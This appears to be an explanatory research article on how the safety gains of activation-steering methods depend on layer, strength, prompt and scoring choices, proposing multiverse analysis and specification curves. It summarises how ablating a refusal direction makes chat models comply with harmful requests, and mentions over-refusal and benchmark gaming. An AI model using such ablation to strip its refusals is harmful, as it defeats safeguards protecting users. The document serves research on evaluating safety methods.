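# How much the safety gains of steering methods depend on layer, strength and prompt choices

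## What steering methods do and which settings they leave open

Steering changes how a language model behaves by editing the numbers it computes internally while it runs. It leaves the model's weights, the parameters learned in training, unchanged. Fine-tuning changes those weights, and prompting changes the input text. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) classes steering as a form of model adaptation alongside these older techniques, with the advantage that an operator can switch it off and restore the original model at once.

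Interest in steering as a safety tool comes from papers reporting that it makes models more truthful or less harmful. The safety gain is the change in a truthfulness or harmfulness score from the unsteered to the steered model. To measure it, researchers have to choose where in the model to make the edit, how large to make it, which example texts to build it from and how to score the answers. Other choices would usually have been just as reasonable, and the size of the gain may depend slightly or heavily on which ones they make.

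### Activations, layers and the residual stream

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, and sends that vector through a series of layers. The models that most steering papers use have a few dozen layers. Within a layer, attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron then processes each token's vector separately. Both add their output to the vector instead of replacing it. This running total is called the residual stream, and its values at a given layer and token are the activations there. After the final layer, the model converts the last token's activations into probabilities for the next token.

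Attention consists of many units called heads, which work in parallel and each add a contribution. Some steering methods edit the whole residual stream, while others edit only the output of selected heads.

These steering methods all rely on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a model represents a concept such as sentiment or truthfulness as a direction in the space of activations, so that moving an activation along the direction strengthens or weakens the concept in the output. Ostermann and colleagues need only a roughly linear structure that is stable enough for the edits to work, and do not claim that the hypothesis holds for every concept, layer and model. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) found a direction in one attention head that separated true from false answers, and a second direction at right angles to it that also did better than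 chance, so researchers have to choose which direction to use.

### From contrast pairs to a steering vector

A simple and very common recipe is the difference in means. It starts from contrast pairs, paired texts of which one shows a behaviour and the other does not. Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Sweep Less, Steer More*, use, among others, a question that offers a quiz worth one dollar today or two dollars in a week. One text ends with the letter for taking the quiz today, which counts as short-sighted, and its partner ends with the letter for waiting. The researcher runs the model on both texts, records the activation at a chosen layer and token, and subtracts one from the other. The average over all N pairs is the steering vector:

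v = (1/N) Σ (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻)

Here hᵢ⁺ is the activation for the text that shows the behaviour, and hᵢ⁻ is the activation for its partner. Both texts contain the same question, so subtracting one activation from the other should remove most of the question's contribution. Averaging over pairs reduces the effect of details specific to any one pair.

When the model later answers a new question, the researcher adds the vector to the activations at the chosen layer:

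h → h + αv

The number α is the strength. A positive α pushes the model towards the behaviour and a negative α pushes it away. The remaining layers process the altered activation as usual.

Suppose, for simplicity, that activations had two numbers instead of several thousand. Two contrast pairs give (5, 2) against (2, 2), and (7, 4) against (2, 3). The differences are (3, 0) and (5, 1), so the steering vector is their average, (4, 0.5). Adding α times this vector to a new activation of (1, 3) gives roughly (2, 3.1) when α = 0.25, which is a small change. When α = 3, it gives (13, 4.5), and little of the original remains. Relative strength is the length of the added vector divided by the typical length of the activations at that layer. If (1, 3) is typical, the relative strength is about 0.3 for α = 0.25 and about 3.8 for α = 3. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026)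 points out that real activations differ in length between layers and model families, so the same α can have little effect in one place and overwhelm the model in another.

### Three methods

Contrastive activation addition, or CAA, applies this method to the residual stream. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) used two-option questions on seven behaviours, including sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user thinks), hallucination and refusal. They appended "A" to one copy of each question and "B" to the other, so that the two texts differed in a single token, and recorded the activations at that letter. At inference they added the vector at one layer, to every token after the user's prompt. To choose the layer, they tested every layer with multipliers of −1 and 1 on 50 questions not used to build the vector, then tested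 a range of strengths at the best layer. They acknowledge that the best layer might differ at other strengths, so the order of the search could have affected which layer they chose. *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) describes an extension of this work that adds the vector to every token position, including the prompt, so the name CAA alone does not specify where the vector is added.

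Inference-time intervention, or ITI, works on attention heads. Li and colleagues paired questions from a truthfulness test with their reference answers, giving 5,918 pairs, each labelled true or false. For every head, they trained a probe, a linear classifier, to classify answers as true or false using only that head's output at the last token. They ranked the heads by probe accuracy (the best reached 83.3%) and kept the top K. For each of those heads they computed the vector from the average false answer to the average true one, which is again a difference in means. At every new token the model generates, ITI shifts each selected head's output along its vector by α standard deviations. Li and colleagues settled on K = 48 and α = 15 after a sweep that used 81 questions. They say they have no theoretical argument for the best values and advise users to tune α by trial and error. The α values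 in ITI and CAA are not on a common scale, because an α of 15 in ITI means fifteen standard deviations, while an α of 1 in CAA means one average difference between paired texts, rescaled so that vectors for different behaviours have the same size.

Removing a direction is a different operation from adding one. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, compared average activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They did this at every layer and at each token that the chat format places after the instruction, which yields one candidate vector per combination, and they chose a single candidate using separate validation prompts. With r as the chosen vector scaled to length one, removal means

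x → x − (r · x) r

at every layer and every token. The formula subtracts exactly as much of the direction as the activation contains, so it has no strength to set. CAA, by contrast, adds a fixed amount however much of the behaviour is already there, a limitation that *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) raises. In all 13 chat models that Arditi and colleagues studied, removing the direction largely stopped the model from refusing harmful requests. Adding it at one layer had the opposite effect and went too far: a model asked about the health benefits of yoga declined, on the ground that yoga can be dangerous.

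Removing a vector can also reduce a chat model's refusals of harmless requests that contain an alarming word, such as a question about how to "kill the lights" in a room. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible*, built a "false refusal" vector from such prompts and removed it from Llama 2 7B Chat. The vector overlapped with genuine refusal, and removing it raised compliance with harmful requests from 2.3% to 46.1%. When they made the vector perpendicular to the ordinary refusal vector before removing it, compliance with harmful requests was only 3.1%, while compliance with a hard set of harmless ones rose from 14.8% to 65.6%.

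Later work has added more settings. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) finds distinct refusal directions for 11 categories of refusal, so the direction a researcher extracts depends on the prompts they collect. *ALTSTEER* (2026) surveys several newer methods that steer towards refusal only when the input looks harmful, or adjust the strength to the input. Someone also has to choose the rule these methods use to recognise harmful input.

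### How studies score truthfulness and refusal

The usual test of truthfulness is *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), which has 817 questions in 38 categories. The questions are designed around common misconceptions, such as whether cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. An answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so a model that always answered "No comment" would score 100%. Studies therefore also score whether an answer is informative. The best model in the original paper, a version of GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, was truthful on 58% of questions but both truthful and informative on only 21%. The human participant scored 94% and 87% on the same two measures.

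In the free-answer form of the test, the model writes a sentence and a person or another model judges it. Lin and colleagues used human judges and also trained a version of GPT-3, called "GPT-judge", to imitate them. It agreed with the human verdicts in 90 to 96% of cases on models it had not seen. Li and colleagues used judges of this type, and their main metric was the truthfulness score multiplied by the informativeness score. When they checked some answers by hand, they found that the judges had slightly overrated truthfulness and underrated informativeness.

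The multiple-choice form needs no judge, but it comes in several versions. Lin and colleagues computed the probability the model gave each reference answer and scored the share that went to the true ones. Li and colleagues counted a question as correct if the true answer ranked first. Other evaluators began to show the model all the options at once and ask it to pick, which allows test-taking tricks because many of the false answers paraphrase one another. TurnTrout (2025) reported in *Gaming TruthfulQA* that a simple decision tree could reach 79.6% with the question hidden. The benchmark's makers responded in January 2025 with a version that has one true and one false option per question. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* reports that models scored much the same on the old and new versions, which suggests that the models of the time were not exploiting the flaw much.

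Surface features of the answers in the two-option version still hint at which one is true. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on six such features, including length, hedging and the number of negations. It picked out true answers with 68.9% accuracy without seeing the questions, where chance is 50%. According to the paper's project page, a quarter of the true answers open with a negation, against 6% of the false ones. Namjoo and colleagues caution that "no" is often the right reply to a question about a misconception, and they have released a cleaned set of 476 pairs. A steering vector that only made the model favour answers beginning with "No" could raise its score, and no one could tell from the score alone that this was the reason.

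Harmlessness tests mostly measure refusal. A simple method is to search the answer for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". This detects formulaic refusals but doesn't show whether an answer without those phrases is harmful or even coherent. Arditi and colleagues therefore reported both a refusal score from phrase matching and a safety score from a separate model trained to recognise harmful content.

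A model can also score perfectly on harmlessness by refusing everything, just as it can on truthfulness by always answering "No comment". To catch this, studies also test for over-refusal. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) supplies 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, with 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) uses a classifier to judge harmful compliance, phrase matching on XSTest to measure over-refusal, and MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, to check that the model keeps its general ability. A single study can therefore use two different rules to decide what counts as a refusal.

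### The choices every study has to make

The methods differ in detail but leave mostly the same settings to be chosen. The table shows how those choices vary across published work.

| Choice | Settings in published work |
|---|---|
| Contrast pairs | Panickssery and colleagues: one question with "A" or "B" appended. Arditi and colleagues: separate sets of harmful and harmless instructions |
| Prompt template | Li and colleagues: a preamble of sample questions when the model answers, none when recording activations |
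| Token position for recording | Panickssery and colleagues: the answer letter. Li and colleagues: the last token of question plus answer |
| Layer or heads | Panickssery and colleagues: one layer. Li and colleagues: 48 heads. Arditi and colleagues: one layer to add, all layers to remove |
| Strength | Li and colleagues: 15 standard deviations. Hundia and colleagues: 1, 2, 3, 5 or 10 times the vector |
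| Tokens steered | Panickssery and colleagues: all tokens after the prompt. Hundia and colleagues: one token, in multiple-choice tests |
| Scoring rule | Li and colleagues: truth times informativeness. Panickssery and colleagues: answer probabilities, and GPT-4 ratings from 1 to 10 |
| Model | Panickssery and colleagues: two sizes of Llama 2 Chat. Arditi and colleagues: 13 chat models |

Some of these settings shape the vector. According to *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026), the groups of examples, the positions at which the researcher records activations and the rule for rescaling them determine its direction. Other settings control how the vector is applied. Most methods edit a single token position or apply the same strength at every position they edit. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) treats this as a limitation and lets the strength vary from token to token. Theory gives little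 help in choosing a strength, and *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) still describes the choice as largely heuristic.

The settings can also interact. Li and colleagues placed a preamble before each question, as was standard for TruthfulQA. It includes an instruction to reply "I have no comment" unless certain, and that reply counts as true. A vector that made the model follow this one instruction more readily would raise the truthfulness score, but it might raise the score less with another preamble. The informativeness score limits this effect, but the results still depend on the preamble.

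A specification is one complete set of choices. Hundia and colleagues, who were looking for a way to choose the layer with less computation, illustrate how many specifications there are. They tried five strengths at each of the 22 layers from 10 to 31, which takes 110 steered runs for one behaviour in one model. With five behaviours and three models, the multiple-choice part of the study comes to 1,650 runs. For free answers, they built the vector in three ways: from the average over all tokens of the response, from its last token, or from the last token before the response begins. Each way needs its own grid of layers and strengths, which adds 4,950 runs.

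Even that grid holds many choices constant. Hundia and colleagues left out layers below 10, because earlier work had found little effect there. They used one set of contrast pairs per behaviour and format, and one judge, GPT-4o-mini, for the free answers. They kept a combination of layer and strength only if more than 28 of 32 answers were reasonably fluent, since a judge can mistake garbled text for the behaviour and score nonsense as hallucination. The cut-off is also a choice, but they report that most combinations were either nearly all fluent or mostly garbled, so nearby cut-offs would probably exclude much the same ones. Testing two prompt templates and two scoring rules would increase the specifications for one behaviour from 110 to 440.

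Few researchers have the resources to run all of that, and Ostermann and colleagues observe that steering still relies on custom code and manual tuning, without shared standards for evaluation. Researchers usually search part of the grid, choose an operating point (one fixed layer and strength) and report the gain there. No published study appears to have done a multiverse analysis, which would run a steering method through every reasonable specification and report all the results. The evidence on how much the settings matter comes from partial sweeps, tests on fresh data and stress tests.

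## How a multiverse analysis and a specification curve work

A specification curve plots all the results of a multiverse analysis in order of size, with the choices behind each result shown below it. Psychologists and statisticians developed both techniques in the 2010s, after failed replications made them doubt how much a single published analysis can show. Researchers have mostly applied the techniques to surveys and experiments on people, so they must be adapted somewhat for steering.

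### Where the methods came from

Researchers analysing a dataset have to decide whom to exclude, how to combine several answers into one score and which statistical model to fit, and several options are often defensible at each step. These choices are called "researcher degrees of freedom", a name that *Making Uncertainty Visible* (Linde, Sun and colleagues, 2026) credits to a 2011 paper by Joseph Simmons, Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn. Trying several options makes a false positive more likely. If there is no real effect and each analysis has a 5% chance of producing a statistically significant result anyway, someone who runs 20 independent analyses has a 64% chance of finding at least one significant result. Analyses of the same data overlap, so the chance is lower than 64%, but it is still above 5%.

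Simmons and colleagues proposed six rules, which mostly require researchers to disclose what they measured, which conditions they ran and which data they left out. Linde and colleagues support such rules but point out that a fully disclosed study still covers only one combination of choices.

Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, argued that the problem arises even when researchers run a single analysis. In a preregistered study, researchers fix their analytic choices φ before they see the data y, and the test result is T(y; φ). More often they look at the data first and then choose what seems sensible, which gives T(y; φ(y)). They run only one test, but different data would have led them to a different one. Gelman and Loken imagine a study of whether Democrats and Republicans do better on a maths test when its questions concern health care or the military. A difference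 only among men would fit the theory, because men might be more ideological, but so would a difference only among women, because women might be more sensitive to context. A researcher who reports whichever pattern appears has not been dishonest, but had many chances to find one.

The same thing happens in steering when a researcher reads a few garbled answers, lowers the strength and then runs the full evaluation once. Openly sweeping the settings and keeping the best one is ordinary tuning in machine learning, and testing that setting on fresh questions corrects for the luck in picking it. But that test doesn't measure how the other settings perform. Gelman and Loken add that multiple possible analyses do little harm when effects are large, samples are big and measurements are precise. On that reasoning, they are less of a problem for a method that cuts the refusal rate from nearly 100%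 to nearly zero than for one that gains four points on a truthfulness test.

Gelman was also one of the four authors of the paper that introduced the multiverse analysis. In *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis*, Steegen et al. (2016) proposed running the same analysis on every dataset that reasonable processing choices could produce. They wanted to show how robust or fragile a result is, and to identify the choices it hinges on. They tried it on a study that had reported a link between the menstrual cycle and religiosity: single women were less religious on their fertile days, while women in relationships were more religious. In the first sample, of 275 women, the p-value was 0.012. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there is no effect.)

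Steegen et al. found five definitions of the fertile days, two ways to estimate the start of the next period, three ways to classify relationships and two rules for excluding women, one with three options and one with two. That makes 5 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 180 combinations. They dropped 60 as inconsistent, such as those that excluded women based on reported cycle length but calculated fertile days from a computed length. Of the remaining 120, only 7 gave a p-value below 0.05, and 6 would be expected if there were no effect.

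Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson added the sorted plot and a statistical test of the whole set of results in a 2015 working paper, *Specification Curve*, and published the journal version in 2020. In its glossary entry *Specification Curve Analysis*, FORRT, a network that teaches open research methods, also distinguishes the method from multiverse analysis by its type of plot and its use of inferential statistics. Linde and colleagues use "multiverse analysis" for the whole family of methods.

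### Listing, running and sorting the specifications

A multiverse analysis and a specification curve both begin with a list of every choice and its reasonable options. Simonsohn and colleagues call a specification reasonable if it is consistent with the theory under test, statistically valid and not redundant with another on the list. Researchers disagree about which specifications meet these criteria. Steegen et al. tried to avoid unfair alternatives by taking them, where possible, from earlier papers by the same research group. A steering researcher can similarly take layers, strengths and templates from published work. Short et al. (2026), in *Multicurious*, a guide to multiverse analysis for several disciplines, observe that such choices are often defensible but rarely have a strong theoretical rationale.

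Redundant options distort the usual summaries, which count each specification equally. If a list contains strengths of 2, 2.01 and 2.02, the median result will lean towards the results near 2. Strength is continuous, so any list of strengths is a sample from a range, and the spacing of the list affects the summary.

The next step is to remove combinations that make no sense. Removing a direction, as Arditi and colleagues did, involves no strength, so a grid that crosses "add or remove" with five strengths should contain five specifications for adding and one for removing. Recording activations at the answer letter is impossible when the contrast prompts are instructions without letters. Saraceno and Calcagnì (2026), in *Towards a Geometric Characterization of Multiverse Analysis*, state that a multiverse need not be the full grid, but that all its specifications must estimate the same quantity,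 or at least comparable ones. Otherwise the results differ partly because the quantity being estimated changes. In steering, a rise in refusals of harmful requests and a fall in refusals of harmless ones are different quantities and need separate curves, but results from two judges that apply the same definition of a truthful answer can share a curve.

Researchers then run all the remaining specifications, or they can run a random sample if there are too many. Linde and colleagues recommend varying only the most important choices, which neuroscientists call a "mini-multiverse". Deciding which choices are important is itself a researcher degree of freedom, so they want the list preregistered. They also want failed runs reported, because computational methods often break down under some settings and researchers rarely report it. The equivalent in steering is a strength at which the model produces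 gibberish. A fluency filter like that of Hundia and colleagues is sensible for finding a good setting, but a multiverse analysis would also include the share of specifications that failed.

Finally, the researcher sorts the results from smallest to largest and plots them from left to right. Under each point, a column of marks shows which options produced that result. If the marks for one layer cluster at the right, that layer is associated with large gains. If the marks for a scoring rule are spread evenly along the plot, the rule makes little difference.

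Simonsohn and colleagues demonstrated the plot on a paper reporting that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people, supposedly because people take them less seriously. The paper had drawn four published critiques, each with its own preferred analysis. Simonsohn and colleagues varied which storms to leave out, how to measure the femininity of a name, which variables to control for, which regression to run and which form the effect should take, giving 1,728 specifications. The estimated effect of a feminine name ranged from one fewer death to 12 more. It had the predicted sign in 1,704 specifications but was statistically significant in only 37. Almost any change to the original analysis made the effect non-significant, even with the original choice of storms and treatment of damages. Readers could therefore judge the finding without deciding which critic was right.

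A multiverse analysis can also support a finding. Linde and colleagues reanalysed a study of whether news outlets cover China more when their country trades more with it. All 144 specifications gave a positive estimate, and in most of them the 95% interval excluded zero.

### Testing the whole curve against a null

The specifications are not independent. They use the same data and differ in details, so a chance pattern that makes one estimate positive will tend to make most of them positive. Counting positive results is therefore not enough to show that an effect is real. Simonsohn and colleagues compare the curve with curves from data constructed to have no effect. For the hurricanes, they randomly shuffled the names among the storms, ran all 1,728 specifications on the shuffled data, and repeated this 500 times. They summarised each curve by its median estimate, the share of estimates with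 the majority sign, and the share that also reached significance. In the real data, 37 specifications were significant. At least that many were significant in 425 of the 500 shuffled datasets, so the p-value for this count is 425/500, or 0.85.

Their other example shows that a simple count can mislead. Researchers had sent employers fictitious CVs under distinctively Black names and other names, and Simonsohn and colleagues ran 90 specifications on the callbacks. In all 90, the CVs with Black names got fewer callbacks. But the p-value for this unanimity was 0.125, because the shuffled curves were often unanimous too. The size of the effect was more unusual, with a median of 3.1 percentage points fewer callbacks, which fewer than 1 in 500 shuffled datasets matched.

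For steering, it is natural to shuffle the labels of the contrast pairs. For each pair, the researcher picks at random which text counts as showing the behaviour, then builds the steering vector as usual. The texts, model and test questions stay the same, but the labels no longer carry information. Repeating the whole grid with many such vectors shows what gains the search produces when the vector has nothing to do with the behaviour.

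The researcher should rescale the shuffled vectors to the same length as the real one, because random label swaps make the differences cancel and shorten the average. In the earlier two-number example, the differences within the pairs were (3, 0) and (5, 1), and their average was (4, 0.5), which has a length of about 4.0. Swapping the labels of the second pair turns its difference into (−5, −1), and the average becomes (−1, −0.5), with a length of about 1.1. With hundreds of pairs, the differences cancel much more. Without rescaling, a shuffled vector at the same α would barely disturb the model, and the real vector might look better only because it was longer. Rescaling makes each shuffled vector a matched control direction, which is a meaningless vector applied with the same force.

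For each shuffle, the researcher should also use the same swapped labels to compute the vectors for every layer and strength in the grid. The shuffled results then depend on one another much as the real results do. A new shuffle for every specification would destroy that dependence and make the null curves look too regular.

The same shuffles can test the best result as well as the median. The researcher records the largest gain in each shuffled grid and compares the largest real gain with them. Simonsohn and colleagues mention an older test by the economist Halbert White that uses the same principle to check whether the best-fitting model in a set fits better than selection alone would explain.

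A small p-value in this test would mean that the labels matter, because the vector raises the score more than an equally strong vector in an arbitrary direction. It would not explain how the vector raises the score. A vector that only made the model start its answers with "No" could also produce a small p-value, because most of the shuffled vectors would not have that effect.

### An invented example with 36 specifications

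The following numbers are invented, to show what a full analysis of a steering method would contain. A researcher considers three layers (early, middle and late), three strengths (low, medium and high), two sets of contrast prompts (A and B) and two scoring rules (1 and 2). This gives 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 36 specifications. Suppose that the safety gain in points follows a simple sum:

gain = 3 + layer + strength + prompts + scoring

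The early, middle and late layers contribute −4, 0 and +4. Low, medium and high strength contribute −1, +3 and −2, so medium is best. Prompt set A adds 1 and set B subtracts 1. Rule 1 adds 2 and rule 2 subtracts 2. The table lists all the results.

| Layer and strength | Set A, rule 1 | Set B, rule 1 | Set A, rule 2 | Set B, rule 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early, low | +1 | −1 | −3 | −5 |
| Early, medium | +5 | +3 | +1 | −1 |
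| Early, high | 0 | −2 | −4 | −6 |
| Middle, low | +5 | +3 | +1 | −1 |
| Middle, medium | +9 | +7 | +5 | +3 |
| Middle, high | +4 | +2 | 0 | −2 |
| Late, low | +9 | +7 | +5 | +3 |
| Late, medium | +13 | +11 | +9 | +7 |
| Late, high | +8 | +6 | +4 | +2 |

The results range from a loss of 6 points to a gain of 13, with a median gain of 3. Steering helps in 25 of the 36 specifications, makes no difference in 2 and does harm in 9. On a specification curve, five of the six best specifications would have a mark in the late-layer row, and five of the six worst would have one in the early-layer row.

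To measure how much of the spread comes from one choice, the researcher averages the gain for each option of that choice, then divides the variance of those averages by the variance of all 36 results. The averages for the three layers are −1, 3 and 7, so their variance is (16 + 0 + 16)/3, or about 10.7. The variance of all the results is about 20.3, so the layer accounts for 52% of the spread. The same calculation gives 23% for strength, 20% for the scoring rule and 5% for the prompts.

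A paper that reported only the late layer, medium strength, set A and rule 1 would report a gain of 13 points, more than four times the median. Readers could not tell that steering at the early layer lowers safety on average, or that changing only the scoring rule would reduce the gain by four points. The usual robustness check, which changes one choice at a time from the best combination, would not reveal much either. It gives gains of +9 and +5 for the other layers, +9 and +8 for the other strengths, +11 for the other prompts and +9 for the other rule. All are positive and above the median, so the method looks robust. The failures appear only when several choices change together. The early layer with high strength gives 0, and also switching to set B and rule 2 lowers it to −6.

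The full table also supports the method at the late layer, where all 12 specifications show a gain. If the researcher had a reason to prefer that layer before seeing the results, such as success at the same depth in other models, "a gain of 2 to 13 points at the late layer" would be a fair and useful claim.

The summary numbers depend on which options the researcher lists. If the researcher had included a fourth layer that behaved exactly like the late one, the median would have risen from 3 to 4 and the share of positive results from 69% to 77%, even though the method was the same. The median therefore summarizes results across the listed options and doesn't estimate what a typical user would get.

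The table also omits the uncertainty in each gain. Saraceno and Calcagnì warn that the range of a set of estimates does not show how uncertain each one is. A score near 50% has a standard error of about 5.6 points on the 81 questions that Li and colleagues used for their sweep, and about 1.7 points on all 817 TruthfulQA questions. On a small test, part of the apparent effect of changing a setting would be noise.

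Testing the example takes many more runs than running it once. Both scoring rules can be applied to the same answers, so the 36 specifications need only 18 steered runs. Building the null distribution from 500 label shuffles takes another 9,000 runs, and it would take 55,000 for the 110 combinations of layer and strength that Hundia and colleagues ran for each behaviour. With 99 shuffles, the example's null distribution takes 1,782 runs and the smallest possible p-value is 0.01, which is enough for most purposes.

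### When the choices interact

In the invented example, each choice adds the same amount regardless of the other choices. Medium strength, for instance, is best at every layer, so a researcher who tunes one setting at a time will find the best combination. Real models may not behave this way, because steering at the same strength can have different effects at different layers.

Suppose that steering works best at high strength in the early layer and at low strength in the late layer. We can represent this by adding 6 points to the gain for the early layer at high strength and the late layer at low strength, and subtracting 6 points for the early layer at low strength and the late layer at high strength. These changes cancel, so the average gain for each layer and each strength stays the same, although the gains for individual combinations change a great deal. The table gives the gain averaged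 over prompts and scoring rules.

| Layer | Low strength | Medium strength | High strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | −8 | +2 | +3 |
| Middle | +2 | +6 | +1 |
| Late | +12 | +10 | −1 |

A researcher who started with high strength would compare gains of +3, +1 and −1 points across the layers and choose the early layer. Tuning the strength at that layer would leave it at high, with a gain of 3 points. The researcher would never test the late layer at low strength, which gains 12 points, but would have found it from a different starting strength. Panickssery and colleagues ran this risk because they fixed the layer before the strength.

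The shares of variance also change: the interaction between layer and strength now accounts for 44%, the layer alone for 29% and strength alone for 13%. The effect of the layer now depends on the strength, so a study that varied the layer at one fixed strength could find a large effect, a small one or one in the opposite direction. Only a grid that varies both can distinguish these cases, and most partial sweeps don't vary all the choices together.

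### The closest precedent in AI safety

The nearest thing to such an analysis in AI safety is *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026), which David Gringras of Harvard University released in March 2026 and revised in October. It studies scaffolds rather than steering. A scaffold is software that companies wrap around a model to make it work through a task in stages, and the paper tests whether a model's safety scores still hold inside one.

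Gringras compared asking models questions directly with using three scaffolds. ReAct lets the model alternate between reasoning and using simple tools. The multi-agent scaffold has a second copy of the model criticise the first answer. Map-reduce splits a question into sub-questions, has the model answer each separately and combines the answers. Gringras ran six leading models on four tests, which covered truthfulness (TruthfulQA), social bias, sycophancy, and the balance between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Gringras preregistered the hypotheses and the main analysis and collected 60,112 scored evaluations. Across all models and tests, 75.9% of direct answers were safe. Map-reduce lowered this by 7.3 percentage points, and the other two scaffolds lowered it by 0.8 points each.

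Gringras's plan listed 29 researcher degrees of freedom, from the choice of judge model to where to cut off a response. It called for 1,000 to 2,000 specifications and 500 random permutations. The paper has a main curve of 18 specifications and an exploratory curve of 384. Gringras records this as a departure from the plan and cautions that counting significant specifications is not a test of the curve. The paper therefore lacks the comparison with a null, which Simonsohn and colleagues regard as the third step of the method.

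The main curve has 18 specifications, which combine three selections of tests, three selections of models and two ways to treat answers that the software could not read. Gringras reports results as odds ratios, where a value below 1 means that safe answers are less likely with the scaffold. For map-reduce, the ratio ran from 0.51 to 0.73 and was significant in all 18 specifications. It was significant in 15 for the multi-agent scaffold and in 12 for ReAct. The exploratory curve varies nine choices. In this curve, map-reduce significantly reduced safety in 233 of its 256 specifications. For the multi-agent scaffold, about 74% of the specifications showed a significant improvement in safety. The main analysis had found a small but significant decline for the same scaffold, and either result would have looked clear if published alone.

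Map-reduce lowered safety in all 18 specifications, but this agreement doesn't explain why. When the scaffold split up a multiple-choice question, the answer options rarely reached the model calls that worked on the parts. Gringras put the options back for 200 questions and five models, which recovered between 40% and 91% of the lost safety for four of the models and none for Llama 4. Much of the decline therefore came from a design detail that was the same in all 18 specifications, and a specification curve can show robustness only to the choices it varies.

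The study also found interactions, where a method's effect depended on the model. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce changed the pooled score by only 0.4 points, but Claude Opus 4.6 became 16.8 points worse and Llama 4 became 18.8 points better. The treatment of unreadable answers could also reverse the direction of an effect. On the multiple-choice tests, ReAct lowered Gemini 3 Pro's safety by 1.6 points when unreadable answers counted as unsafe, but raised it by 0.6 points when they were left out.

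The choice of scoring method had larger effects. An earlier version of the paper detected refusals by searching for keywords, although the preregistered plan was to use a model as judge. Gringras compared the two methods on five exploratory findings and found that the keyword method had created, reversed or overstated four of them. In one, the difference changed from −14.2 points to +3.6.

A separate exploratory experiment with 4,400 records used the same questions in multiple-choice and open-ended form. Measured safety was higher in the open-ended form, by 4.8 points on the bias test, 5.7 on TruthfulQA and 19.6 on sycophancy. The score on MMLU, the general-ability exam, was 9.2 points lower. Software extracted the multiple-choice answers, while a model judged the open-ended ones, so these differences reflect the combined effect of format and scoring. The TruthfulQA figure is based on only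 30 questions.

Gringras also calculated that the choice of test explains 15.1% of the variation in outcomes and the choice of scaffold 0.5%. These shares are not comparable with the 52% for the layer in the invented example, because they describe variation between individual answers, each scored safe or unsafe, rather than between the gains of whole specifications. Most of the variation between answers comes from differences between questions. A test can also explain much of the variation by being harder than the others, without changing the effect of the scaffold.

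The same distinction limits what the format result implies for steering. A safety gain is the difference between the scores with and without steering. If open-ended questions raise both scores by 5.7 points, the gain stays the same. Format changes the gain only if it shifts the two scores by different amounts, and measuring that would require testing each format with and without steering.

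## Three views of what sensitivity to settings shows

Researchers can agree on every number in a specification curve and still disagree about whether the steering method works. Suppose the curve runs from a clear loss of safety at some settings to a large gain at others. The tuning view is that layer and strength are part of the method, so losses at badly chosen settings don't count against it. The generality view is that a gain confined to some settings and some models is weak evidence that the method works in general. The justified-set view is that neither judgement means much until researchers have decided which specifications are reasonable enough to include. Few papers on steering explicitly defend one of these views, but there is a good case for each.

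### Settings as part of the method

On the tuning view, the layer and strength of a steering vector should be tuned, just as engineers tune the learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes a neural network's weights. If the learning rate is much too high, the network learns nothing, and engineers lower the rate rather than conclude that training does not work. Similarly, a truthfulness vector is expected to fail at a layer where the model does not yet represent truthfulness, or at a strength that overwhelms the activations. On this view, a median that includes results from such settings does not measure the method as proposed.

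Inference-time intervention (ITI), from 2023, is an early example of careful tuning. Li and colleagues chose the number of heads, K, and the strength, α, with a sweep. In that sweep, the score for truth times informativeness rose with strength and then fell. They advise users who mainly want to avoid false answers to raise α, and those who also want helpful answers to be more careful, because a strongly steered model replies "I have no comment" more often.

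Li and colleagues tested the method on the 817 TruthfulQA questions, which they split into two halves. They used one half to train the probes, choose the heads and compute the vectors, and scored the steered model on the other. Then they swapped the halves and combined the answers, so the model was never scored on questions used to build its steering vectors. Steering raised LLaMA-7B's share of true answers from 31.6% to 54.5% and lowered its share of informative answers from 96.7% to 93.3%. The product of the two shares rose from about 31% to about 51%, so the model did not become more truthful merely by declining to answer.

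The 81 questions used to choose K and α appear to be among the 817 test questions, so the tuning and test sets are not fully separate. But those 81 are only a tenth of the test and could account for at most 10 of the 23 points gained. The search for a good strength also did not create the gain by itself. Li and colleagues compared several kinds of direction, finding the best α for each separately. A random direction at its best strength left the model at 32.3% true answers, while the difference in means reached 45.1%.

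That 45.1% is well below the headline figure of 54.5% for the same model and the same kind of vector. The comparison used α = 20 instead of 15, which may explain part of the gap. In another comparison, which used only 5% of the questions to build the vectors, the steered model scored 49.1%. Chance probably matters too. Li and colleagues call their results stable and give a standard deviation of 0.053 for the truthfulness score over five runs. The column is headed in per cent, but a standard deviation of 0.053% would mean the runs differed by about one question, so the figure is more likely a fraction, equal to 5.3 percentage points. The size of the gain is therefore uncertain, although all three scores are far above 31.6%.

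Supporters of the tuning view, who treat the settings as part of the method, must also include the procedure for finding them, along with the labelled questions and test runs it needs. An engineer can tune a learning rate by watching the training error, which the training run produces anyway, but an operator who wants to steer a new model towards truthfulness needs a separate test of truthfulness. The operator also has to hope that a setting that works well on the test will work well for real users.

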